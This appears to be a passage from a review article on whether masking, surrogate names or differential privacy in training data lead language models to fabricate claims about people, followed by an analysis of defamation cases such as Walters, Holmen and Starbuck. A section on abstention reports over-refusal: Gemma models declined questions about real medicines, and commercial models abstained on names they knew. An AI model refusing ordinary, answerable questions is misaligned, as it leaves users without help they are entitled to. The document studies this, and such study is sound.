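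Pal and colleagues left out one combination, training on masked text and testing on original text, because they foresaw no practical use for it. However, this combination occurs when a chatbot is trained on masked data and then asked about a real person.

Deleting personal details can damage sentences more visibly than replacing them with placeholders. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivacyMind*, give the example of a sentence about Alan Gates visiting a medical centre. Deleting his name leaves the sentence without a subject, while replacing it with \<NAME> keeps the grammar intact. But when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical questions and answers, the two treatments lowered performance by about the same amount. On one set, the smaller model's word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.463 to 0.447 with deletion and 0.445 with placeholders.

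The privacy measure was the share of generated words that a detector tagged as personal details. It fell from 2.3 percent to 1.3 percent with deletion and to 1.4 percent with placeholders. The measure doesn't distinguish a leaked name from an invented one, so it can't show whether either treatment caused fabrication.

Masking personal details doesn't always hurt a model's performance. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues trained models on text with placeholders, and these models did better on language tasks than models trained on the original text.

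### Masks against realistic surrogates

In direct comparisons, surrogates have at most a small advantage over placeholders. Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, trained models to summarize news and classify film reviews using original text, numbered placeholders or realistic surrogate names, and repeated the comparison with two name detectors. Models trained on original text produced summaries that scored 42.82 for overlap with reference summaries. Training with surrogates scored 0.34 points higher than training with placeholders with one detector and 1.2 points higher with the other. On film reviews, surrogates were ahead by less than half a point.

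The choice of detector had a larger effect on the summaries. In a separate test, spaCy missed 23 percent of people's names and Flair missed 2.5 percent. Switching from spaCy to Flair lowered the summary score by 2.54 points with placeholders and 1.68 with surrogates, apparently because Flair changed more of the text. Scores on treated text may therefore be high partly because the detector missed some names.

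Yermilov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize surrogate text. It scored at least 97 out of 100 on text from the two systems that looked up substitute names in a database, and 75 when language models chose the substitutes. Realistic names can leave detectable inconsistencies, such as a United States president called John Smith. A large model might learn to detect some of these inconsistencies, but nobody has shown that it would then treat the details as unreliable.

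Landes and colleagues tested how well their hospital models found personal details in other medical records. Averaged across the kinds of detail, the large RoBERTa model scored 98.4 after training on masks and 98.2 after training on surrogates. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, scored 97.7 with masks and 98.0 with surrogates. RoBERTa's higher score with masks is surprising because the test records themselves contained realistic surrogates, which should have favoured models trained on similar text.

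| Study | Treatments compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Original text and masks | Task accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Original text, deletion and placeholders | Similarity to reference answers; share of words tagged as personal details |
| Yermilov and colleagues | Original text, placeholders and surrogates | Summary overlap and classification accuracy |
| Landes and colleagues | Masks and surrogates | Accuracy at tagging personal details |

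None of these four studies counted false claims about people. A wrong surname lowers a summary's overlap score about as much as any other wrong word, although the error could be far more serious for the person named. Good task accuracy suggests that surrogates preserve ordinary language skills, but it doesn't show that they are safe for the people whose details they replace.

### Training a model to abstain

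Developers can add abstention training to any of these data treatments, and chat training often includes some. On Lu and colleagues' questions about invented subjects, Llama 3.1 8B abstained or gave no usable answer 33.5 percent of the time before chat training and 79.5 percent after. Chat training also changes other things, so refusal examples may not account for all of the increase. Size alone does not ensure abstention, since a Mistral chat model with 123 billion parameters abstained on only 32.1 percent of the questions.

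Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond "I don't know" to questions about people they had never seen, but name-based clues weakened this training. As the surname clues became more reliable, the models abstained less often on people they had not seen and also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. In a test on one mid-sized model, training it to abstain on some attributes did not make it abstain on others. A developer relying on such a model would need refusal examples for every kind of detail, including birthplaces and employers.

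Recent commercial models are much better at recognizing invented names. Li and Shi gave pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which one they knew more about. The models chose the fictional name in only one of the 684 pairs that included a fictional name and one the model knew. But when both names were real and a model's earlier answers showed that it knew only one of them, the model often answered that it knew neither.

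| Model | Chose the name it knew | Chose the name it didn't know | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 9% | 16% |

The last column measures over-refusal only roughly, because it comes from a comparison task and relies on one earlier answer per name. It doesn't give the share of ordinary questions these models wrongly decline. The abstention rate rose to 35–64 percent when the name the model didn't know was the more widely recognized of the two, but there were few such pairs.

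Refusing too often can also make a model look better than it is. In *HalluLens*, Google's Gemma models declined every question about nonexistent medicines, but they also declined questions about real ones. The "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows the tradeoff more clearly, since it prevented about five false answers for each correct answer lost.

*RWKU* (2024), a test of unlearning for famous people, found that training a model to refuse usually produced refusals, while methods that suppress the true answer tended to produce wrong answers. With one of those methods, the model attributed Alanis Morissette's song "You Oughta Know" to "Alanis Nashe". But as in the unlearning experiments described earlier, refusals may only hide what a model knows. In one example with an adversarial prompt, the model trained to refuse still named Morissette.

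## Does differential privacy avoid fabrication?

Unlike deletion and placeholders, differential privacy (DP) leaves the true details in the training text and limits how much the model can learn from any one record. It adds no invented employers or birth dates to the data. But a model that learns very little from Tamsin Orrelby's record may still answer questions about her by guessing.

### What the guarantee covers

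Suppose a developer trains a model twice, the second time with one record missing. DP requires the two results to be hard to tell apart. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes:

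Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, which should be less than one divided by the number of records. The limit also holds for anything people later do with the model, such as asking it a question.

Say Orrelby's birth date appears in a single record, and a model that never saw the record would guess the date correctly one time in 20,000. Ignoring δ, the most a private model could do is:

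- At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so it could give the right date at most 0.04 percent of the time.
- At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the limit is 15 percent.
- At ε = 16, e^ε is about 8.9 million. The limit is above 100 percent, so the inequality rules nothing out.

The privacy parameters ε and δ set an upper limit on what a model can leak, but they don't estimate how much it will leak. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how much they memorize, depending on the training settings.

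The inequality does not depend on whether an output is true. It keeps the private model close to a model trained without Orrelby's record, so if that model would make up a birth date, the private one probably will too. For someone mentioned once, DP should therefore lead to much the same guesses as deletion.

### How private training works

Ordinary training uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each model parameter to reduce the loss. DP-SGD, the method Abadi and colleagues describe, changes several steps of this procedure.

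1. It draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each example.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every parameter, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the model using this noisy average.
5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

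The clipping rule is:

clipped gradient = g / max(1, length of g / C)

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays the same. Surprising records tend to have large gradients, so clipping usually affects them most.

One example can now move the model by at most C, but a thousand examples that push in the same direction can move it by up to 1,000C, while the amount of noise stays the same. The model therefore learns grammar and well-known facts much better than a detail that appears once.

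The last step, accounting, determines the ε that a developer can claim. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each using 1 percent of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. An older theorem gives an ε of 9.34 for this training run, while their method proves a tighter bound of 1.26 for the same model. Two published values of ε are therefore comparable only if the developers calculated them in similar ways.

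### A record is not a person

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Google used DP from the start of training for VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, defines a record as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Their sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record.

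According to a blog post about VaultGemma (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

A person who appears in k records has a weaker guarantee, with these values in place of ε and δ:

ε for k records = kε

δ for k records = k × e^(kε) × δ

VaultGemma's δ is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If Orrelby appears in ten of its training sequences, her ε is 20 and her δ is about 0.53, which leaves almost no formal protection. A more careful calculation might give somewhat better values, but the protection falls quickly with each additional sequence that mentions her.

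Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers know which data belongs to whom. Web text rarely comes with that information. Even when it does, the unit would include only what Orrelby wrote. Other people's documents about her would fall outside it, as the colleagues' emails about Jane Doe's cancer did in the earlier example.

The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with DP doesn't protect the people in its original training data. VaultGemma was pretrained with DP, but when Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned it without DP, it memorized their planted canaries about as well as Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

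### Teaching a model new facts

The main evidence on fabrication comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They chose it because its training data is public and ends in 2020, so it could not include newer Wikipedia articles. They collected 124 such articles about AI and 231 about science, mixed them with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, and trained the model to write an article from its title. Many of the AI articles overlap. Several mention DeepSeek, for example, so a model trained with differential privacy had a chance to learn about it.

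They then had each model write articles on the new topics and measured FActScore, here the share of claims that the original Wikipedia article supports.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On the AI topics, the model trained at ε = 8 did no better than one that had not been trained on the articles. Every model did better on the science topics, probably because GPT-J had already been trained on other text about many of the concepts.

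The differences are small, and one of them is uncertain. When the researchers treated every generated article as a separate observation, both private models were significantly worse than the ordinary one. That test somewhat overstates the certainty, because articles on the same topic are not independent. In a stricter test, which compared each model's worst article on each topic, the gap on AI topics at ε = 16 was no longer significant (p = 0.079), but the other three gaps still were.

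The scores also depend on the checker. When a different language model checked the science articles, the scores were 48.6 percent without DP, 47.5 at ε = 16 and 46.9 at ε = 8. Those scores are for the least random of four text-generation settings. The gap between scores with and without DP was wider at the next setting and almost vanished at the two most random ones.

Human ratings support the main result. Five computer science students rated claims from 30 pairs of AI articles, each with one article written without DP and one written at ε = 16. Both articles had a FActScore of at least 50 percent in half of the pairs, and below 50 percent in the other half.

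| Average human rating | Without DP | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring articles: true | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Higher-scoring articles: supported by the source | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Lower-scoring articles: true | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Lower-scoring articles: supported by the source | 0.19 | 0.09 |

FActScore counts a claim as unsupported if it doesn't appear in the Wikipedia article, even if the claim is true. The drop in support therefore overstates the increase in false statements.

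### More false claims, or fewer true ones?

A model's FActScore can fall because the model makes more false claims or fewer true ones. Ramesh and colleagues grouped similar claims, and their counts of these groups show which happened.

| Topics and training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI, without DP | 1,198 | 1,992 |
| AI, ε = 16 | 1,103 | 2,002 |
| AI, ε = 8 | 1,019 | 2,011 |
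| Science, without DP | 2,896 | 2,417 |
| Science, ε = 16 | 2,467 | 2,128 |
| Science, ε = 8 | 2,378 | 2,222 |

At ε = 8, the private models made 15 percent fewer distinct supported claims on AI topics and 18 percent fewer on science. Unsupported claims rose by 1 percent on AI topics and fell by 8 percent on science. The main change was therefore a loss of supported claims, which made any given claim less likely to be supported. The private models also wrote slightly less, about 80 words per article on AI topics instead of 87. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) had earlier found shorter output too.

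A control experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J only on Wikipedia articles it had already seen, then tested it on the new AI topics. This time the private models did better, scoring 36.7 percent at ε = 16 and 37.4 percent at ε = 8, against 32.7 percent without DP. The science results were similar. DP training seems to increase fabrication when the training data contains new facts that the private model fails to learn, rather than on every unfamiliar subject.

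Private fine-tuning also barely changed GPT-J's accuracy on material from its original training data. On 250 older Wikipedia articles from that data, it scored 29.7 percent before fine-tuning, 30.4 after fine-tuning without DP, 29.5 with DP at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8. By contrast, counterfactual tuning greatly reduced accuracy on unrelated questions in experiments by Ye and colleagues, although they trained much more intensively on a few people.

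The private models could still write quite specific descriptions of new topics. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, both described a video game. The ε = 16 model described a first-person shooter with two types of enemies, while the ε = 8 model described a free-to-play game and mentioned studios including "Black Hole Interactive". The model trained without DP correctly described AlphaEvolve as a model but wrongly said it was used to generate the structures of organic molecules.

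The private models repeated many of their false claims from one article to the next, which the researchers take as evidence that DP shifts a model systematically towards certain errors. But the ordinary model made almost as many recurring unsupported claims on AI topics, 494 compared with 509 at ε = 8. Recurring supported claims changed more, falling from 242 to 174. A simpler explanation for why the private models called AlphaEvolve a video game is that the name sounds like one, and they had learned too little about the real system to describe it correctly.

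### A model trained privately from the start

Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with models trained without DP. They included GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, because it performs about as well as VaultGemma on standard tests. The table shows the FActScores.

| Model | AI | Science | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
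| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| First Gemma, 2 billion | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was significantly worse than all three ordinary Gemma models. On the science articles, its average score was not significantly different from GPT-2 XL's (p = 0.75), even though VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2 XL is older than all of them. When the researchers compared only the worst article on each topic, GPT-2 XL was slightly ahead.

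None of these models matches VaultGemma exactly. Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data. DP also led VaultGemma's developers to use shorter sequences, to make batches of about 518,000 examples feasible. Some of the gap could come from these differences, and the experiment can't show how much.

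The technical report's own tests suggest that DP training hurts recall of specific facts most. On a test of everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.2 percent and Gemma 3 scored 49.3. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent and Gemma 3 scored 39.8. But DP did reduce memorization. The developers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and never detected it continuing one, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without DP had memorized a detectable amount.

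### Why noise could lead to guessing

Ramesh and colleagues propose that differential privacy spreads a model's probability over more possible next tokens, including false ones. They first demonstrated this with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. They invented statements that each link one of 40 people to one of 25 foods and one of 25 places, and designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements as true. The model learned from 200 samples of the true statements by counting which word followed which. The researchers then added random noise to all the counts, including those for pairs that never occurred, and reset any negative counts to zero. The share of false statements among the 3,000 that the model generated rose as the noise increased.

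As a simplified example, suppose "soup" follows Orrelby's name three times in the data and no other food ever does. Without noise, the model gives soup a probability of 100 percent. Adding noise with an average size of 1 to the count for each of the 25 foods makes about half of the 24 zero counts negative, and these are reset to zero. The other 12 rise to about 1 each. Soup then has roughly 3 of 15 counts, or 20 percent, and foods that never followed her name share the other 80 percent. If soup had followed her name 30 times, it would have about 30 of 42 counts, or 71 percent.

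Repeating some of the training statements, as Miao and Kearns did, had the opposite effect and reduced fabrication modestly in the same toy model.

Language models don't store a table of counts, so the researchers checked whether GPT-J showed a similar pattern. They counted how many tokens it took to cover 90 percent of the model's probability at each position. The private models' predictions were flatter, meaning they were spread over more tokens, especially at ε = 8. But their predictions were also flatter on the older Wikipedia articles, where they fabricated no more than the ordinary model, so flatness alone can't be the cause.

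The researchers suggest that some extra uncertainty does little harm if the true answer remains the most likely one, but that false answers seem more likely to overtake it on new topics. They compared the sets of likely tokens in the private and ordinary models, on a scale where 1 means that the sets are identical. At ε = 16, the overlap was 0.71 on old articles and 0.62 on new ones. This difference is modest, and it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the private models had not learned the new facts.

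DP can have a similar effect when a developer applies it to a model's answers instead of its training. In *PEARL*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2026) studied private systems that retrieve documents before answering. They found more hallucinations and more exposure of personal details when the retrieved documents conflicted more with what the model would have answered without them.

A developer might not notice this from the usual quality checks. The private GPT-J models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary model did, which normally indicates more predictable, fluent writing, but they still had lower FActScores.

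### How often must a fact appear?

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria, to find out how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch (pass through the data) for 15 epochs. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model's average probability for the right answers was at least 50 percent.

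| Privacy | Repetitions per epoch that already trained GPT-2 needed |
|---|---|
| No DP | 1 |
| ε = 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| ε = 30 | 60 |
| ε = 13 or 6 | More than 60, if it could learn the facts at all |

At sixty repetitions per epoch, the model saw the fact 900 times. A GPT-2 model trained from random parameters did worse, needing 30 repetitions per epoch at ε = 1,311 and learning nothing at stricter settings. An ε of 1,311 is too large to be a useful formal guarantee, so even nominal noise made learning much harder in this experiment.

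These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs. The researchers used batches of 64, and an epoch had 580 examples if the data consisted only of the made-up facts. The program divides the noise by the batch size, so VaultGemma's batches, which were about 8,000 times larger, reduce the noise far more. VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2, so a model can learn some facts at an ε below 13. The experiment is better evidence that repetition matters than of how many repetitions a real model needs.

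### Weak truths and planted falsehoods

DP and replacement can both lead a model to give a false birth year for Orrelby, but for different reasons. The table shows the expected answers if each method works as intended and the model doesn't abstain.

| Treatment | Her birth year is in one document | Her birth year is in very many documents |
|---|---|---|
| The same fake every time | The fake, or a general guess | The fake, with confidence |
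| A random fake each time | The fake, or a general guess | One of many fakes, or a general guess |
| DP | A general guess | The true year |

More evidence about a person makes a model trained with differential privacy more accurate, whereas under consistent replacement it makes the model more confident in the same falsehood. The drawback of differential privacy is that it limits learning of rare facts whether they are private or public. It weakens the model's learning of the year of an obscure scientist's discovery as much as that of an obscure patient's diagnosis, while replacement could leave the discovery year unchanged in the data.

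A developer could also combine DP with replacement. DP limits a false record's influence as much as a true one's, so a model would learn little from a single document that gives Orrelby a fake employer. If name replacement attached her epilepsy to Clara Benwick in one document, DP would limit how much that document could affect what the model says about a real Clara Benwick. DP would offer much less protection against a fake that a tool repeats in thousands of documents. Kapelinski and Kreutz combined DP with replacement, but they used codes and measured memorization, so nobody has tested this with false claims about people.

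The evidence on DP itself is still thin. The models were small, with 1 to 6 billion parameters, and fewer for GPT-2 in the repetition experiment. All the tests of real facts used Wikipedia topics rather than private individuals. Ramesh and colleagues also did not train the models to abstain. They expect such training could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It might work rather well on a model trained with DP, because the model's flatter predictions could signal that it lacks an answer, but that depends on whether the model is most uncertain where it is most often wrong.

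Another possible remedy is distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. *Decreasing Inconsistencies in Differentially Private Language Models through Self-Distillation* reports that combining it with DP-SGD reduced hallucinations by an average of 91 percent. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this method, but they tried one that adds less noise to the parameters rated most important. It brought no consistent improvement, and they found gaps in the proof that it is private.

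No one appears to have repeated their experiments on a larger private model, and there may be no suitable one. In June 2026, Kapelinski and Kreutz still described VaultGemma as the largest open model trained with DP from the beginning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk that month on Google's privacy software, focused on fine-tuning Gemma models with companies' own data. The GPT-J results are more relevant to that use. They suggest that a company could protect its records this way without damaging what the model has already learned, but that the model may learn few of the rarer facts in those records and write something else instead.

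## What do defamation and data-protection cases show about the cause?

Since 2023, people and companies in several countries have sued or complained to privacy regulators over false statements by AI systems. Nothing public in the cases below connects a falsehood to replaced details in training data. The rulings contain little about causes, because a judge can decide whether a statement was defamatory and whether the company was at fault without finding out why the system produced it. But the filings often record what the user typed, what the system answered and what was true, which is usually enough to suggest a likely cause.

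It also matters whether the system searched the web. If it did, the model could have misread the pages it found. Otherwise, the answer came from the conversation and the model's training, so replaced details in the training data could have had more influence.

### Misread search results

In late 2024, salespeople at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers told the company they had learned from Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued Wolf River. But the attorney general had sued several other solar companies, as Mealey's reported in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025).

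The claim came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates from web pages and places above many search results. Wolf River alleges that Google cited numerous pages for the claim and that none of them contained it. The most likely explanation is that the model merged information about the other companies with information about Wolf River. Replacing personal details in training data is an unlikely cause, because privacy tools mainly change details about individuals and Wolf River is a company.

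No court has yet decided whether the statements were defamatory. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. According to the same post, the case is stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract.

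A German case looks similar. Google's AI Overview wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams when people searched for either one and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The added word may have contributed by bringing up pages about other companies' scams. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and held it directly responsible for them, as PPC Land reported in *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The order is preliminary, and Google told reporters it would appeal.

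### Confused roles

James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In that story, Keene is a prisoner who befriends Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving a life sentence, to get a confession. Keene is now suing Google. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The complaint also alleges that Google later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women.

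In June 2026 an overview allegedly placed Keene's life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall, the other main figure in the story, is imprisoned. The system therefore seems to have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene. Some other alleged errors are smaller and harder to explain. In September 2026, for example, an overview mentioned a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy, but Keene denies ever facing a weapons charge.

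Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Keene alleges that he complained to Google several times starting in May 2025 and that the company privately apologized for an unknown error. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

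Microsoft's Copilot similarly portrayed Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Copilot can search the web, so it may have found his byline on articles about the crimes and mistaken him for the perpetrator. German prosecutors declined to pursue his complaint, and no court has ruled on whether Microsoft is liable.

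ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in 2023, before it routinely searched the web. It named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal, when he was actually the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI, but no court ruled on the claim.

In these three cases the crimes were real and the person was connected to them. Confusion between the people in a story is a much simpler explanation than name replacement. Name replacement can also attach a real crime to the wrong person, but a tool that draws surrogates at random from 10,000 full names would pick any particular name only once in 10,000 times, so it would hardly ever choose the informant, reporter or whistleblower from the same affair. None of these cases clearly involves two people with the same name.

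### A summary of a document the model could not read

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, filed what appears to be the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of the conversation that led to the suit. It is one side's brief, but it relies largely on chat logs and sworn testimony.

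On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist and friend of Walters, asked ChatGPT to summarize a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarized correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web access, replied that it could not read documents online. When he entered the link again, it described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. On his next attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters.

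Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. The case number ChatGPT gave belonged to an unrelated case. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters's lawyers call the invented lawsuit "Gottlieb v. Walters", after the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb.

This is close to a controlled comparison. The same user asked the same system about the same document on the same day, and the summary was accurate when the model had the text and false when it had only a link. The lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorized it. The link contained the foundation's web address and the word "Complaint", which may have been enough for the model to make up a plausible lawsuit. The model may also have learned to associate Walters with the foundation, because he acted as its spokesperson.

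The next day, Riehl and Walters entered exactly the same prompts and did not get the false claim again. If the model had learned a fake detail that consistently linked Walters to embezzlement, it would probably have repeated the claim, but two failed attempts to reproduce it are weak evidence.

OpenAI won the case on 19 May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate output and on Riehl's admission that he had not believed the answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters failed to show the necessary fault by OpenAI.

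### True family details and an invented crime

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that two boys aged 7 and 10 had been found dead in a pond in Trondheim in December 2020. It said Holmen was their father and had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But he is from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, writes that the age gap in the story was close to the real one. ChatGPT gave the answer before it used web search for such questions.

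The true details might have come from training data or from the conversation. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and The Decoder points out that noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. Noyb says ChatGPT's memory of other chats was switched off.

Coincidence is also possible. About 4 percent of Norwegians live in Trondheim. Suppose ChatGPT chose the town in proportion to population, gave the family three children a fifth of the time, and made each child a boy half the time. The chance of getting both the town and the three sons right would be:

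0.04 × 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.001

That chance is one in 1,000, or less if the ages also have to fit. This is small for one person, but a great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and a false story that happens to match someone's family is more likely to lead to a complaint.

A replacement tool that missed some details would not explain why the story combined true family details with a false crime, because these tools substitute one employer or birth date for another and don't add a murder. Name replacement could have produced the story if the tool had given a real murderer the surrogate "Arve Hjalmar Holmen", but a tool is unlikely to choose a full three-part name, and the murderer's family would also have had to resemble Holmen's by coincidence.

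noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder. This makes confusion with a namesake less likely, but it can't rule out name replacement, because a developer would have changed the name only in its own copy of the text. A search for the events themselves would be more informative. If a newspaper had reported the same deaths in Trondheim under another father's name, either confusion or replacement would become more plausible.

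Later answers suggest that ChatGPT was guessing. A couple of further searches for Holmen's name still produced false information about him but no longer mentioned murder, according to DLN News (2025). The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. However, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in the meantime, and noyb maintains that the accusation could be reproduced in other accounts, though it has not shared its evidence.

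Norway's data-protection authority received the complaint in March 2025, and the Irish authority has since taken the lead on it. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026.

### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he alleges its AI systems made between August and October 2025. According to Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025), Gemma, one of Google's models, generated false claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, was at the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and had restraining orders against him. It allegedly cited nonexistent articles from real news organizations to support these claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

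The alleged details changed from one answer to the next. Gemma gave the accusers at least half a dozen different names, and Starbuck alleges that none of these women exist. One answer reported no legal cases over the accusations, while another described Starbuck's aggressive lawsuits against his accusers. Gemma also gave his wife's real name in a story about a fictional nanny.

This variation suggests that the details were invented. Some of the questions may also have encouraged invention, such as one asking how many victims Starbuck had. Random surrogates could also produce varied names, but they would not explain the accusations, since nothing suggests that the training data contained true reports of such conduct under his name.

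Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot made the same false claim about January 6, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He later dropped that case. A fake inserted by one company's privacy tool would not explain why both Google's and Meta's systems made this error. Both might have learned to associate conservative activists with that day.

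It's unclear whether Google's systems searched the web before giving these answers. Some of the links they supplied were dead, which suggests the systems made them up but doesn't prove they didn't search.

On 24 July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She assumed that Starbuck's factual allegations were true, as judges must at this stage, and considered only whether he could conceivably win. She made no finding about what caused the statements.

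| Case | Web search | Likely cause | Latest decision or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River v. Google | Yes | Misread search results | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Yes | Misread search results | Preliminary order against Google, May 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Yes | Confused roles | Part of the suit may proceed, September 2026 |
| Bernklau | Probably | Confused roles | No court ruling |
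| Hood | No | Confused roles | No court ruling |
| Walters v. OpenAI | No | Invented summary of an unread document | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Holmen's complaint | No | Invention; source of the true details unknown | Pending |
| Starbuck v. Google | Unclear | Invention | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |

### Did the chatbot reveal a designed bias?

Starbuck also alleges that Google's chatbot generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Such a bias would be a different cause from any considered so far, because Google would have intended the falsehoods.

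Adams let the allegation stand for now. Google argued that the admission probably resulted from manipulative questions, but a judge can't draw that inference in Google's favour on a motion to dismiss. Adams called the theory sensational but left open the possibility that the system could examine its own design. The court can revisit the question after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

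The admission provides almost no evidence of what caused the statements. A language model normally has no access to its developer's instructions to staff or to records of its own training. It can generate an explanation of its behaviour the same way it generates a biography, and many people online have accused Google of political bias, so the model had plenty of text to imitate.

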